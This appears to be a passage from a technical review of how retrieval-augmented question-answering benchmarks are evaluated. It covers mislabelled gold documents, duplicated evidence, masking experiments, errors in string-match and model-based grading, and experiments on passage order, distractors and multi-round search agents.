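With the weakest retriever, 375 of the 548 inputs without a gold document lacked the answer, so the rule that marks such inputs as failures had a precision of .68. With the three expanded searches, 30 of 163 lacked it, for a precision of .18. A good retriever leaves few real failures, and most of the inputs that the rule still marks as failures contain the answer in a document that wasn't labeled as gold.

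In one false miss, a user asked why glucose meters detect glucose and no other sugar. The retriever returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only to D-glucose. The gold document contains this passage word for word, but the labels count the retrieved copy as irrelevant. With the expanded searches, 41% of false misses rested on a document that the dataset builders had collected as a hard negative for the same question. Another 14% rested on a near-copy of a gold document, 19% on the gold document of another question in the conversation, and 13% on a different part of the gold page. Any builder who collects hard distractors with a strong retriever faces the problem of hard negatives that hold the answer.

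#### Checks on the judges

One objection is that language models too readily judge that on-topic documents contain the answer, and better retrievers return more on-topic documents. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this objection in five ways.

The first check, which needed no judge, was a count of inputs that lacked a gold document but contained a nearly verbatim copy of one. The share was 1.6% for the weakest retriever, rose to 6.0% and 16.4% for the next two, and fell to 9.5% for the strongest. These figures are lower limits on the rate of false misses.

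Precision fell according to all six judges, which were Qwen3-14B, four smaller models and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude labelled 250 inputs without knowing the retriever or the gold labels. The judges agreed much less on individual inputs, with a kappa of only .38 and .49 between Claude and the two larger judges, so the trend is more reliable than any one figure in the table.

As a negative control, the judges also received documents retrieved for a different conversation. Qwen3-14B accepted none of these 858 inputs and phi-4 accepted 4.1%. Correcting for phi-4's false acceptances lowers the false-miss shares only slightly, to 25% and 70% at the two ends of the table. The smaller judges accepted 7% to 31%, so their absolute rates are of little use.

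The fourth check used a reader model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 62–67% of the false misses correctly, compared with 23–30% of the inputs that phi-4 judged insufficient. With no documents, it answered 1%. The 1% is weak evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory, because its instructions required it to refuse those questions, and it refused 99% of them. The gap between the first two figures is more convincing.

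The last check compared phi-4's judgments with human labels from MTRAG, another conversational benchmark, whose annotators recorded the passages they had rejected. phi-4 accepted 59% of the gold passages and 8% of the rejected ones. Most false misses, however, involve passages that no annotator saw, so they have no human check. All the judges also saw the reference answer, which could make them lenient in the same way.

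On MTRAG, precision fell from .72 to .50 and false misses rose from 23% to between 38% and 40%. Its strongest retriever has an nDCG@10 of .42. On RECOR, at an nDCG@10 of .44, precision was .44 and the rate of false misses was 45%. The two benchmarks therefore agree fairly well at similar retrieval quality, although MTRAG has human labels and no collected hard negatives.

#### What the wrong labels do to results

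Gold-based labels can make a bad method look like the best one. A common measure of how well a model recognises insufficient evidence is AUROC, the probability that it gives a random sufficient input a higher score than a random insufficient one. Under the gold-based labels, the best detector for every retriever was the retriever's own score, which takes no account of what the documents contain. Under phi-4's labels, the best detector was a reader's stated probability that the question is answerable, and its AUROC was up to .19 higher than under the gold-based labels. The retriever's score should do well under gold-based labels, since it mostly predicts whether the retriever found the gold document.

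Kochergin and Konovalov also listed 258 comparisons that a typical study might report, such as which of two readers refuses more often. Replacing the gold-based labels with phi-4's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed the statistical significance of 25 and the direction of none. A researcher who deletes the gold document from a single-gold input to create an unanswerable question also assumes that only that document holds the answer, and needs to check that no distractor does.

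### The same fact in several places

Long reports state the same fact in several places, so repeated evidence is easier to study in them than in Wikipedia chunks. *One Fact, Many Places* cites a question about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 of the report, but the answer, 92%, also appears in a sentence on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

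The audit used Claude to search for such copies in two benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc, which has questions about whole PDF documents, and MMDocRAG, which supplies 15 retrieved passages and images per question. A strict copy had to state the same value for the same thing. MMLongBench-Doc had a strict copy outside the gold evidence in 19.5% of 154 test questions. In MMDocRAG, an unlabelled passage or image supplied a required fact by itself in 28.1% of 196 questions. (The 24% quoted earlier for this benchmark leaves out questions where no gold evidence states the fact.)

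Two people rechecked 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed 28 of the 30 strict copies, and both found copies in 4 of the 30 questions Claude had marked as having none. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the rates to 30–33% and 34–36%, though the correction rests on very few questions. The rate also depends heavily on document type. It was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides in MMLongBench-Doc, so the rate for encyclopedia passages can't be inferred from either benchmark.

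Copies affect comparisons between systems. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, counting copies as correct raised the share of questions for which BM25 ranked a correct page first from 19.6% to 43.5%. The best image-based retriever rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, so the gap between the two shrank by almost half. Over all 208 questions, the gains were only 3 to 5 points.

MMDocRAG also grades which passages a model cites. *One Fact, Many Places* rescored the published outputs of 91 systems, giving credit for a missed gold passage if the system had cited another passage with the same facts. GPT-4.1 remained first, but the order reversed in 11.4% of pairs among the 65 better systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 9th to 19th, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on the benchmark rose from 20th to 4th. The old score rewarded systems that cited every passage containing the same facts. The systems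 that fell cited about five passages per question, compared with about two for the trained Qwen models.

### Covering up the evidence

A common way to test whether a model used a passage is to cover the passage and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, the passage seems unnecessary. This inference can fail when another page contains a copy of the evidence, as a masking experiment on 157 facts from the long PDFs demonstrates. Each model received six pages that included the gold evidence and, for 56 of the facts, a copy on another page. The experimenters covered the gold evidence with a gray box, then also covered every known copy. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. The last column shows the share that stayed correct after the first mask but not the second.

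| Model | Correct answers with a copy in the input | Gold covered | All copies covered | Lost only when all were covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For 41–56% of these answers, covering only the gold evidence would therefore wrongly suggest that the model didn't need the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers. Memory can't explain much either, because without the document three of the models answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9% correctly.

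The samples are small, and two models failed a validity test that the experimenters had set in advance. For facts with no known copy, at most 20% of the answers that needed the document were supposed to survive when the gold evidence was covered, but 20.4% survived for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of these cases, the fact was still in the input, for instance in a picture that the mask left uncovered. Such answers survive both masks, so they understate the effect. The experimenters also chose inputs that contained a copy, so the table doesn't show how often copies occur in practice.

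*One Fact, Many Places* separates three properties that people often confuse. A region is *necessary* if removing it alone changes the answer. An answer *depends on a fact* if removing every statement of the fact changes it. A region is the *source* if the model read the answer there. Suppose an input on the Nobel question contains both the list of laureates and Röntgen's biography, and each names him as the first winner. Masking either passage alone leaves the answer unchanged, but masking both changes it, so neither passage is necessary even though the answer depends on the fact. Masking can't identify the source, because the results would be the same whether the model reads the list and uses the biography only as a backup or does the reverse.

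The same problem affects the necessity rates that Tao and colleagues measured on multi-hop questions. When a model still answers a MuSiQue question after losing one gold paragraph, another passage may state the missing fact. Removing every statement of the fact would distinguish these cases from guesses and memory, but that requires finding the copies first. An automatic search in *One Fact, Many Places* found only about half of the pages with copies, but covering what it found closed 78–79% of the gap between covering the gold alone and covering all known copies.

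### Errors in scoring the answers

Even if the labels are perfect, grading errors can make the score wrong. Gao and colleagues found that string matching wrongly rejected 18% of 200 HotpotQA answers, for reasons such as "three" instead of "3" or "Bill Clinton" instead of "William Jefferson Clinton". They switched to GPT-4o mini as a judge and checked 400 of its verdicts by hand. In 17 of them (4.25%), it had rejected a correct answer.

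String matching can also accept wrong answers. In the data of Joren and colleagues, the accepted answer to a question about Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere is *The Rings of Power*. A response that described a series about the forging of the Rings of Power passed the string check without answering the question. Rejecting correct answers was a much more common error. With sufficient context on MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.1% by string match and 83.4% when a language model graded the answers.

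The error also depends on whether the context is sufficient. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MuSiQue, the string score was 66% of the judge's score when the context was sufficient and 49% when it was not. For Gemini, the figures were 72% and 68%. One likely reason is that models given the evidence copy its wording, and the accepted answer often comes from the same text. String matching makes the advantage of sufficient context look larger as a ratio but smaller in points. By string match, Claude's accuracy was about 2.5 times as high with sufficient context as without it, a difference of 29.0 points. By the judge's grades, it was about 1.8 times as high, a difference of 33.6 points.

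Machine judges also have biases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It marked 10.8% of all answers wrong that people considered correct, and 0.9% correct that people considered wrong. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% when people judged it and 62.1% when the machine did. Many of the rejected answers were true but less specific than the reference answer.

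Using several judges has limited benefit because they often make the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of the answers that people marked correct. The two judges also agreed in accepting 9.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over judges can't remove an error they share. Judges that rely on the same reference all tend to reject correct answers it omits, while judges with no reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. In the Harry Potter example, a judge given only the cinema date will probably reject the date of the premiere.

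### Which findings the errors change

Leaked answers can't easily create a position gap. Suppose that a share $\ell$ of inputs has a distractor that also states the accepted answer, and that the reader gets those questions right equally often wherever the gold document sits. Then the measured gap is

$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1-\ell)\,G_{\text{clean}}.$$

With $\ell = 0.2$, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap of 22 points would be 27.5 on clean inputs. Distractors that support a different answer could instead inflate the measured gap. They tend to be near the front in the original data, because the distractors are in order of relevance, and they compete most with the gold document when it is in a less favoured position. The rerun on unambiguous questions is the best evidence that this effect is small. The finding that the 2023 models were sensitive to position therefore holds, although the exact size of the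 gap is uncertain.

Distractors that contain the answer are a bigger problem for comparisons of hard and random distractors. A retriever is more likely than random sampling to return a passage that answers the question, so a weak filter makes hard distractors look less harmful than they are. A better retriever returns more passages that contain the answer, but it also makes the other distractors more misleading, and the two effects can't be separated using the final score alone. This is less of a concern for the results of Gao and colleagues, because a language model had screened their distractors for paraphrased answers.

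The errors distort results most when scoring refusals. The gold-based rule can reverse the result of a comparison, and no correction to the average score fixes this, because the errors increase as the retriever improves.

Reported accuracy is usually too low, by an amount that depends on the dataset, but the ranking of models changes less. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a language model recheck the answers that the official scorers of four image-question benchmarks had marked wrong. Scores rose by 7.5 to 10.8 points on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. The ranking of the four open models tested stayed the same on two benchmarks, and on each of the other two, only one neighbouring pair swapped places. This kind of recheck can only raise scores, because it doesn't cover wrong answers that were marked correct. When two models are a point or two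 apart, their order is still uncertain, and a person would have to grade the questions on which they differ.

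## Comparisons with real retrieval

Missing labels and grading errors make a score inaccurate, but even a perfectly labelled single-gold test describes only one of the situations that a search produces. A real search can return no passage with the answer, one, or several, often with hard distractors among them. Let $w_n$ be the share of questions for which the search returns $n$ passages with the answer, and $A_n$ the reader's accuracy on those questions. Then

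$$\text{system accuracy} = w_0A_0 + w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + \dots$$

A single-gold test measures only $A_1$, and only with the distractors its builder chose. Predicting the whole sum also requires the weights and some reason to think that the other terms behave like $A_1$.

### Reading further down the list

Liu and colleagues made a first comparison in 2023. They kept the questions and retriever of their main test but gave the models the top $k$ search results, unfiltered and with no planted gold document. As $k$ grew, the retriever found the answer for more questions, but the models' accuracy levelled off long before the retriever's recall did. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. At roughly 147 tokens per passage, it also added some 4,400 tokens per question.

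Liu and colleagues concluded that the readers were not using the extra passages effectively, and suggested moving the relevant passages towards the start or returning fewer of them. The single-gold results support this, since accuracy fell as the input grew. But a reader that used the passages effectively would also level off to some extent. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56% of the questions correctly without any passages. If passages 21 to 50 brought in the answer to another 5 questions in 100, and the model could already answer 56% of those, even perfect reading would add only 2.2 percentage points. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because questions that are hard for a retriever tend to concern obscure facts. These models are also long out of date, so the point at which they levelled off is only of historical interest.

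### Real results in different orders

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested whether the position gap survives in real search results. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. They searched a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, split into 27.5 million passages, using BM25 or the embedding-based retriever BGE, each with and without a reranker that reordered the first 25 results. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters answered the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages contained an answer and which responses were correct, so the study did not rely on string matching.

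They began with a controlled test on 500 questions from each set. Each input had one relevant passage and four distractors, which they chose by their distracting effect (the probability that a model answers from a passage when it should decline). Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones above 0.8. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 7B, in per cent:

| Distractors | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
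|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Three weak, one hard in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Three weak, one hard in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

With weak distractors, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.9 points, so in this test the difficulty of a single distractor mattered more than the position of the evidence.

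The position of the hard distractor also mattered. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one through an input of ten passages that otherwise held only weak distractors. The model gave an answer instead of declining 36 to 44% of the time when the hard distractor was near the start or the end, and 28 to 34% of the time when it was in the middle. Earlier studies had found the same U-shaped curve for gold documents. In one of their examples, the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The relevant passage comes second and mentions the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City, while a passage about the Summer Games alone lists Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996 when the Summer Games passage came fifth and 2002 when it came third.

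Cuconasu and colleagues then gave the readers the actual top five results for another 500 questions from each set, in five orders. They used the retriever's own ranking, its reverse, and a random shuffle. A fourth order put the highest-ranked passages where the reader had done best in the controlled test. A fifth put them where distractors had done least harm, on the theory that the highest-ranked passages are also the most distracting. With BGE and the reranker, accuracy was:

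| Reader | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Top passages in best slots | Top passages in least distracting slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No order differed significantly from shuffling. The same was true of the other three pipelines, which used Qwen, and of a further retriever, ColBERT. With ten passages, the only significant difference was for BGE without the reranker, where the best-slot order scored 71.0% and shuffling scored 68.9%. The study made about 60 such comparisons across both list lengths at the 5% level, so chance alone could easily produce one significant difference.

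The choice of retriever mattered far more. With shuffled passages, Qwen scored 51.0% on the top five from BM25, 59.8% after reranking, 68.4% with BGE, and 71.0% with BGE and the reranker.

#### Why the order made so little difference

Cuconasu and colleagues explain the result by noting that retrievers tend to rank both relevant and misleading passages near the top. For 63% of questions, the ten highest-ranked passages from BGE included at least one hard distractor. The share was 66% after reranking and 51% for BM25. Any rule that moves the top-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore helps both kinds of passage, and the two effects roughly cancel.

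This is plausible, but part of the result would occur even without hard distractors. When a search returns no relevant passage, reordering cannot help. When it returns three, one of them is likely to be in a good position in any order. If a third of the questions have exactly one relevant passage in the top five, a position gap of 3.7 points on those questions shrinks to 1.2 points over the whole set. Splitting the results by the number of relevant passages would distinguish the two explanations.

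Memorized answers also hide some of the effect of passage order. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72.1% without any passages (74.6% on Natural Questions, 92.2% on TriviaQA and 49.6% on PopQA) and scored between 74.3% and 75.5% with five retrieved passages. When passages add only two or three points to a model's accuracy, their order can make little difference.

The lack of a significant difference between orders doesn't show that order has no effect. Each figure in the table rests on 1,500 questions. If a new order flips one answer in ten between right and wrong, the difference between two orders has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the study could easily miss a one-point effect. With BGE and the reranker, the ranked order scored 0.3 to 2.5 points below shuffling for all four readers, with both five and ten passages. These eight results aren't independent, since they share questions and passages,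 but they are weak evidence that putting the best passage farthest from the question slightly lowers accuracy.

Cuconasu and colleagues restrict their conclusions to short factual questions and note that multi-hop questions might behave differently. They also tested only lists of five and ten passages. In much longer lists, order does seem to matter. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, gave four reader models between 176 and 920 lines that an embedding model had retrieved from a long text, then the same lines reordered by a reranker. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of reader and length and fell in two, and the average went from 71% to 86%. Each combination had only eight questions, all about two planted facts, one about a vegan character and one about a lactose-intolerant character. The rest of the text came from books and presumably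 contained few remarks about anybody's diet, so moving the best lines to the front would bring few hard distractors with them. The result is therefore compatible with Cuconasu and colleagues' explanation.

### Finding all the evidence

In their main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues used questions that need several facts. They required each reader to return its answer with the numbers of the lines that support it. A reader can then answer correctly without citing the right evidence, or cite the right evidence and answer incorrectly.

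MultiHop-RAG has 609 news articles and questions that need two to four facts from different articles. It splits the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranks them with an embedding model. The top ten chunks included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of 2,255 questions, but all of them for only 19%. A benchmark with a single gold document per question can't show this difference, because retrieving at least one gold document means retrieving all of them.

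They then tested three readers on 50 of the questions under two conditions. In one, the reader got the top-ranked chunks from the whole collection. In the other, it got every article that contained a necessary fact, plus 20 others chosen at random, for an average of about 58,000 tokens. The figures are percentages:

| Reader | Correct, 10 chunks | Correct, 200 chunks | Correct, whole articles | Correct and fully cited, 4 chunks | Correct and fully cited, 200 chunks | Correct and fully cited, whole articles |
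|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 | 34 | 22 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 | 26 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 | 26 | 20 | 28 |

With ten chunks, the readers scored 26 to 34 points lower than with whole articles. Banerjee and colleagues warn that this gap does not isolate the effect of reading chunks instead of articles, because the whole articles always contained the evidence, while the chunks had to be retrieved and could miss it.

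The title's claim that reading isn't the bottleneck seems too strong. With 200 chunks, the retriever had found every necessary fact for 90% of the 50 questions, and the input was nearly as long as the whole articles. The readers still scored 8 to 12 points lower than with the whole articles. One likely reason is that the 200 chunks were those most similar to the question, so most were probably hard distractors, whereas the 20 extra articles were random. Losing accuracy to hard distractors is a reading failure, and it appears only when the search is broad enough to bring in the evidence.

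GPT-5's 60% accuracy with ten chunks is also surprisingly high, because the search had found all the labelled evidence for only 28% of those 50 questions. GPT-5 must have answered at least 16 questions correctly without all of that evidence. It may have guessed, remembered the news, or found the fact in an unlabelled article (a false miss).

The columns that require full citation aren't comparable with each other. With four chunks, the search had found all the facts for only 14% of the questions, yet GPT-5 was "correct and fully cited" on 34%. This is probably because facts the search missed had no line in the input, so the scoring did not require the reader to cite them. As a result, answers from short inputs look better supported than they are. The low scores with whole articles are more informative, because every necessary fact was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of those questions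 correctly but cited all the evidence for only 8%, so a correct answer from it was weak evidence that it had used every fact.

#### A comparison with the same documents

Banerjee and colleagues matched the two conditions better in a second collection of questions about research papers. Each question identified the right paper only by a short cue, such as an author's surname, and came with that paper and ten others. The reader got either all 11 papers or the three highest-ranked paragraphs from them. A language model graded the answers 0, 0.5 or 1. On the 38 answerable questions, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70 with all the papers and 0.57 with the better of two ways of presenting the three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.67 and 0.54. The other three readers also did better with all the papers, by 0.05 to 0.12. Each average has a standard error of about 0.07 because there were so few questions.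 However, three open-weight models showed the same pattern on 150 answerable questions, with gaps of 0.07 to 0.24.

Readers given only three paragraphs in a plain list and readers given the papers looked about equal over all 50 questions, 12 of which had no answer. The readers given three paragraphs refused 24 to 40% of the answerable questions, against 13 to 18% for those given the papers, but refusing was correct on the 12 unanswerable ones. A single-gold test would not show this tradeoff.

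Banerjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the search. A paragraph from the middle of a paper rarely mentions the paper's title, so they added the title to each paragraph before computing its vector, then searched all the papers again. The top ten paragraphs now held all the evidence for 61.0% of 200 questions, up from 43.5%. Four of the five readers scored about 0.10 to 0.13 higher on the answerable questions, and all of that gain came from retrieval because the text format had not changed. The readers still scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower than they had with whole papers.

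Language models can answer more accurately from a few retrieved pages than from a whole document. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about charts and tables in long documents, nine models averaged 78.8% with only the gold pages, 74.4% with the three highest-ranked pages, and 72.3% with the full document. The drop from gold to retrieved pages had different causes in different models. When the search had found all the gold pages, the drop was small for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra but still large for the Gemini models, which often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A controlled test with a few distractor pages would probably reveal the Gemini models' weakness, but it would not measure how often the search misses pages the other models need.

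### Agents that search in several rounds

Many newer systems are agents, which write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. Their scores depend on the queries, the retriever and how well they read the results. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a fixed collection of documents in which people have marked the evidence for each question.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built such a collection from BrowseComp, a set of questions with deliberately hard-to-find answers. OpenAI's o3 model searched the web for pages that support each clue in a question, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the annotators, 830 passed. Each has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support the clues, and 2.9 of these are gold documents, which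 contain the final answer. A gold document need not state the answer explicitly. For example, it can be a list of someone's papers if the question asks how many they have published. Web searches on simpler parts of each question supplied the hard distractors, bringing the collection to 100,195 documents.

Given only the evidence documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to search, it answered 14.6% correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with a strong embedding-based retriever. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with the evidence and 10.4% when searching with the stronger retriever. GPT-4.1's lead was about 10 points when both models had the evidence, but it was more than three times as accurate when both searched with the stronger retriever. GPT-4.1 issued almost nine queries per question and Qwen3-32B fewer than one, a difference that a test with a fixed set of passages would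 not measure.

Part of the loss occurs because the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document gives the answer within those tokens. When Chen, Ma and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

#### Sorting the errors

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on the same 830 questions with the same retriever, and sorted each failure by what the agent had found. If $G$ is the set of gold documents that turned up at any point in the search, a wrong answer is

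- a *retrieval gap* if $G$ is empty, and
- a *utilization gap* if $G$ contains at least one document.

Retrieval gaps accounted for 52 to 64% of the errors of five agents and 48% of Kimi K2.6's. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar overall scores (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps, while most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. The overall scores alone don't show that the two agents need different improvements.

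There is strong evidence that search decides the outcome. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. The comparison is between agents on the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The 2.2% also suggests that memory and unlabelled copies of the answer rarely help on this benchmark. In *CORE* (2026), Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the same six agents, answered only 4.6% of the questions when it could not search.

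The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. An agent may find the page with the answer before it has worked out whom the question is about, and so not recognise the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues would count this as a utilization gap, though better searching for the other clues might have prevented it. Some agents also ran out of time or space and never answered. Excluding these unfinished runs lowers the retrieval share of Kimi's errors from 48.0% to 24.4%. For Kimi and two other agents, between 18% and 20% of the answers marked wrong closely resembled the correct one, with extra text or different punctuation, and may be scoring errors.

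Their estimate of the best possible reader has a similar difficulty. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents and no search, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. As Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out, this 28-point difference combines search failures with the change of reader. It also includes the effect of distractors, which were absent from GPT-4o's input. The agents made a median of 14 to 33 searches with five results each, and search results filled 66 to 85% of their context. The evidence mostly arrived early, so it was often followed by dozens of results that added nothing. This resembles a very long multi-document test with the gold documents near the start, so some of the 28 points may be an ordinary position or distractor effect.

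Real searches also produce the kind of distractor that experimenters try to build. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three commercial search services on 100 questions. With each service, the agent gave between 53 and 57 wrong answers even though the correct answer's text appeared in its results. One question concerned Blake Shelton's wins in a certain period. One result listed the five winning seasons from 2015 to 2023, but nearby results repeated that he had won nine times in all, and the agent answered nine. The paper acknowledges that the answer string can also appear in a passage that doesn't support the answer, so not all of these cases are reading failures.

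Controls from the earlier experiments also work on agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection before the agent searched it, so any correct answer had to come from memory, a guess or an unlabelled document. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the evidence into other languages and tested agents both with search and with the evidence supplied. Supplying the evidence raised accuracy by more than 55 points on the original documents and by about 65 to 75 points on the translated ones. Even when given all the evidence, every agent did worse on the translations, so that part of the loss can't be due to search.

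### Predicting one kind of result from the other

A controlled test can show that a reader has a weakness, but the size of the effect may be different in a complete system. The clearest case is the position gap, which was small in lists of five real results, where few of the answers depended on one particular passage, and apparently large when the evidence was scattered over hundreds of retrieved lines. The harm from hard distractors seems to carry over more reliably, because real retrievers return such distractors, and return more of them as they improve.

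Rankings of readers may carry over to real retrieval better than scores do. In the test with 11 research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of five models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the worst, both with whole papers and with the better form of retrieval. GPT-5 moved from fourth to second, but the test had only 38 questions, so this could be chance. Rankings may not carry over as well to search agents. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found a substantial gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, and traced much of it to how each model responds when it finds only weak evidence for a guess about the answer. One failure is to keep pursuing the first guess. A model that receives all its passages at once never has to decide whether to drop a guess and search again.

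In tests of complete systems, a drop in accuracy can have several causes at once. The most useful designs take real questions and real search results and change one thing. Cuconasu and colleagues varied the order of the passages, and Banerjee and colleagues varied the titles in the search index. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varies the amount of evidence. For each BrowseComp-Plus question, it builds up to three inputs whose lengths differ by no more than 10%. One has only on-topic documents without the answer, one adds evidence documents that lack the answer text, and one includes a gold document. Accuracy on the first input measures what the model can do without evidence, and accuracy on the third measures how well it reads evidence it has been given. As in earlier tests, the third input must contain the exact text of the answer, so questions whose answer a reader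 has to work out, such as the number of papers on a list, can drop out of the test.
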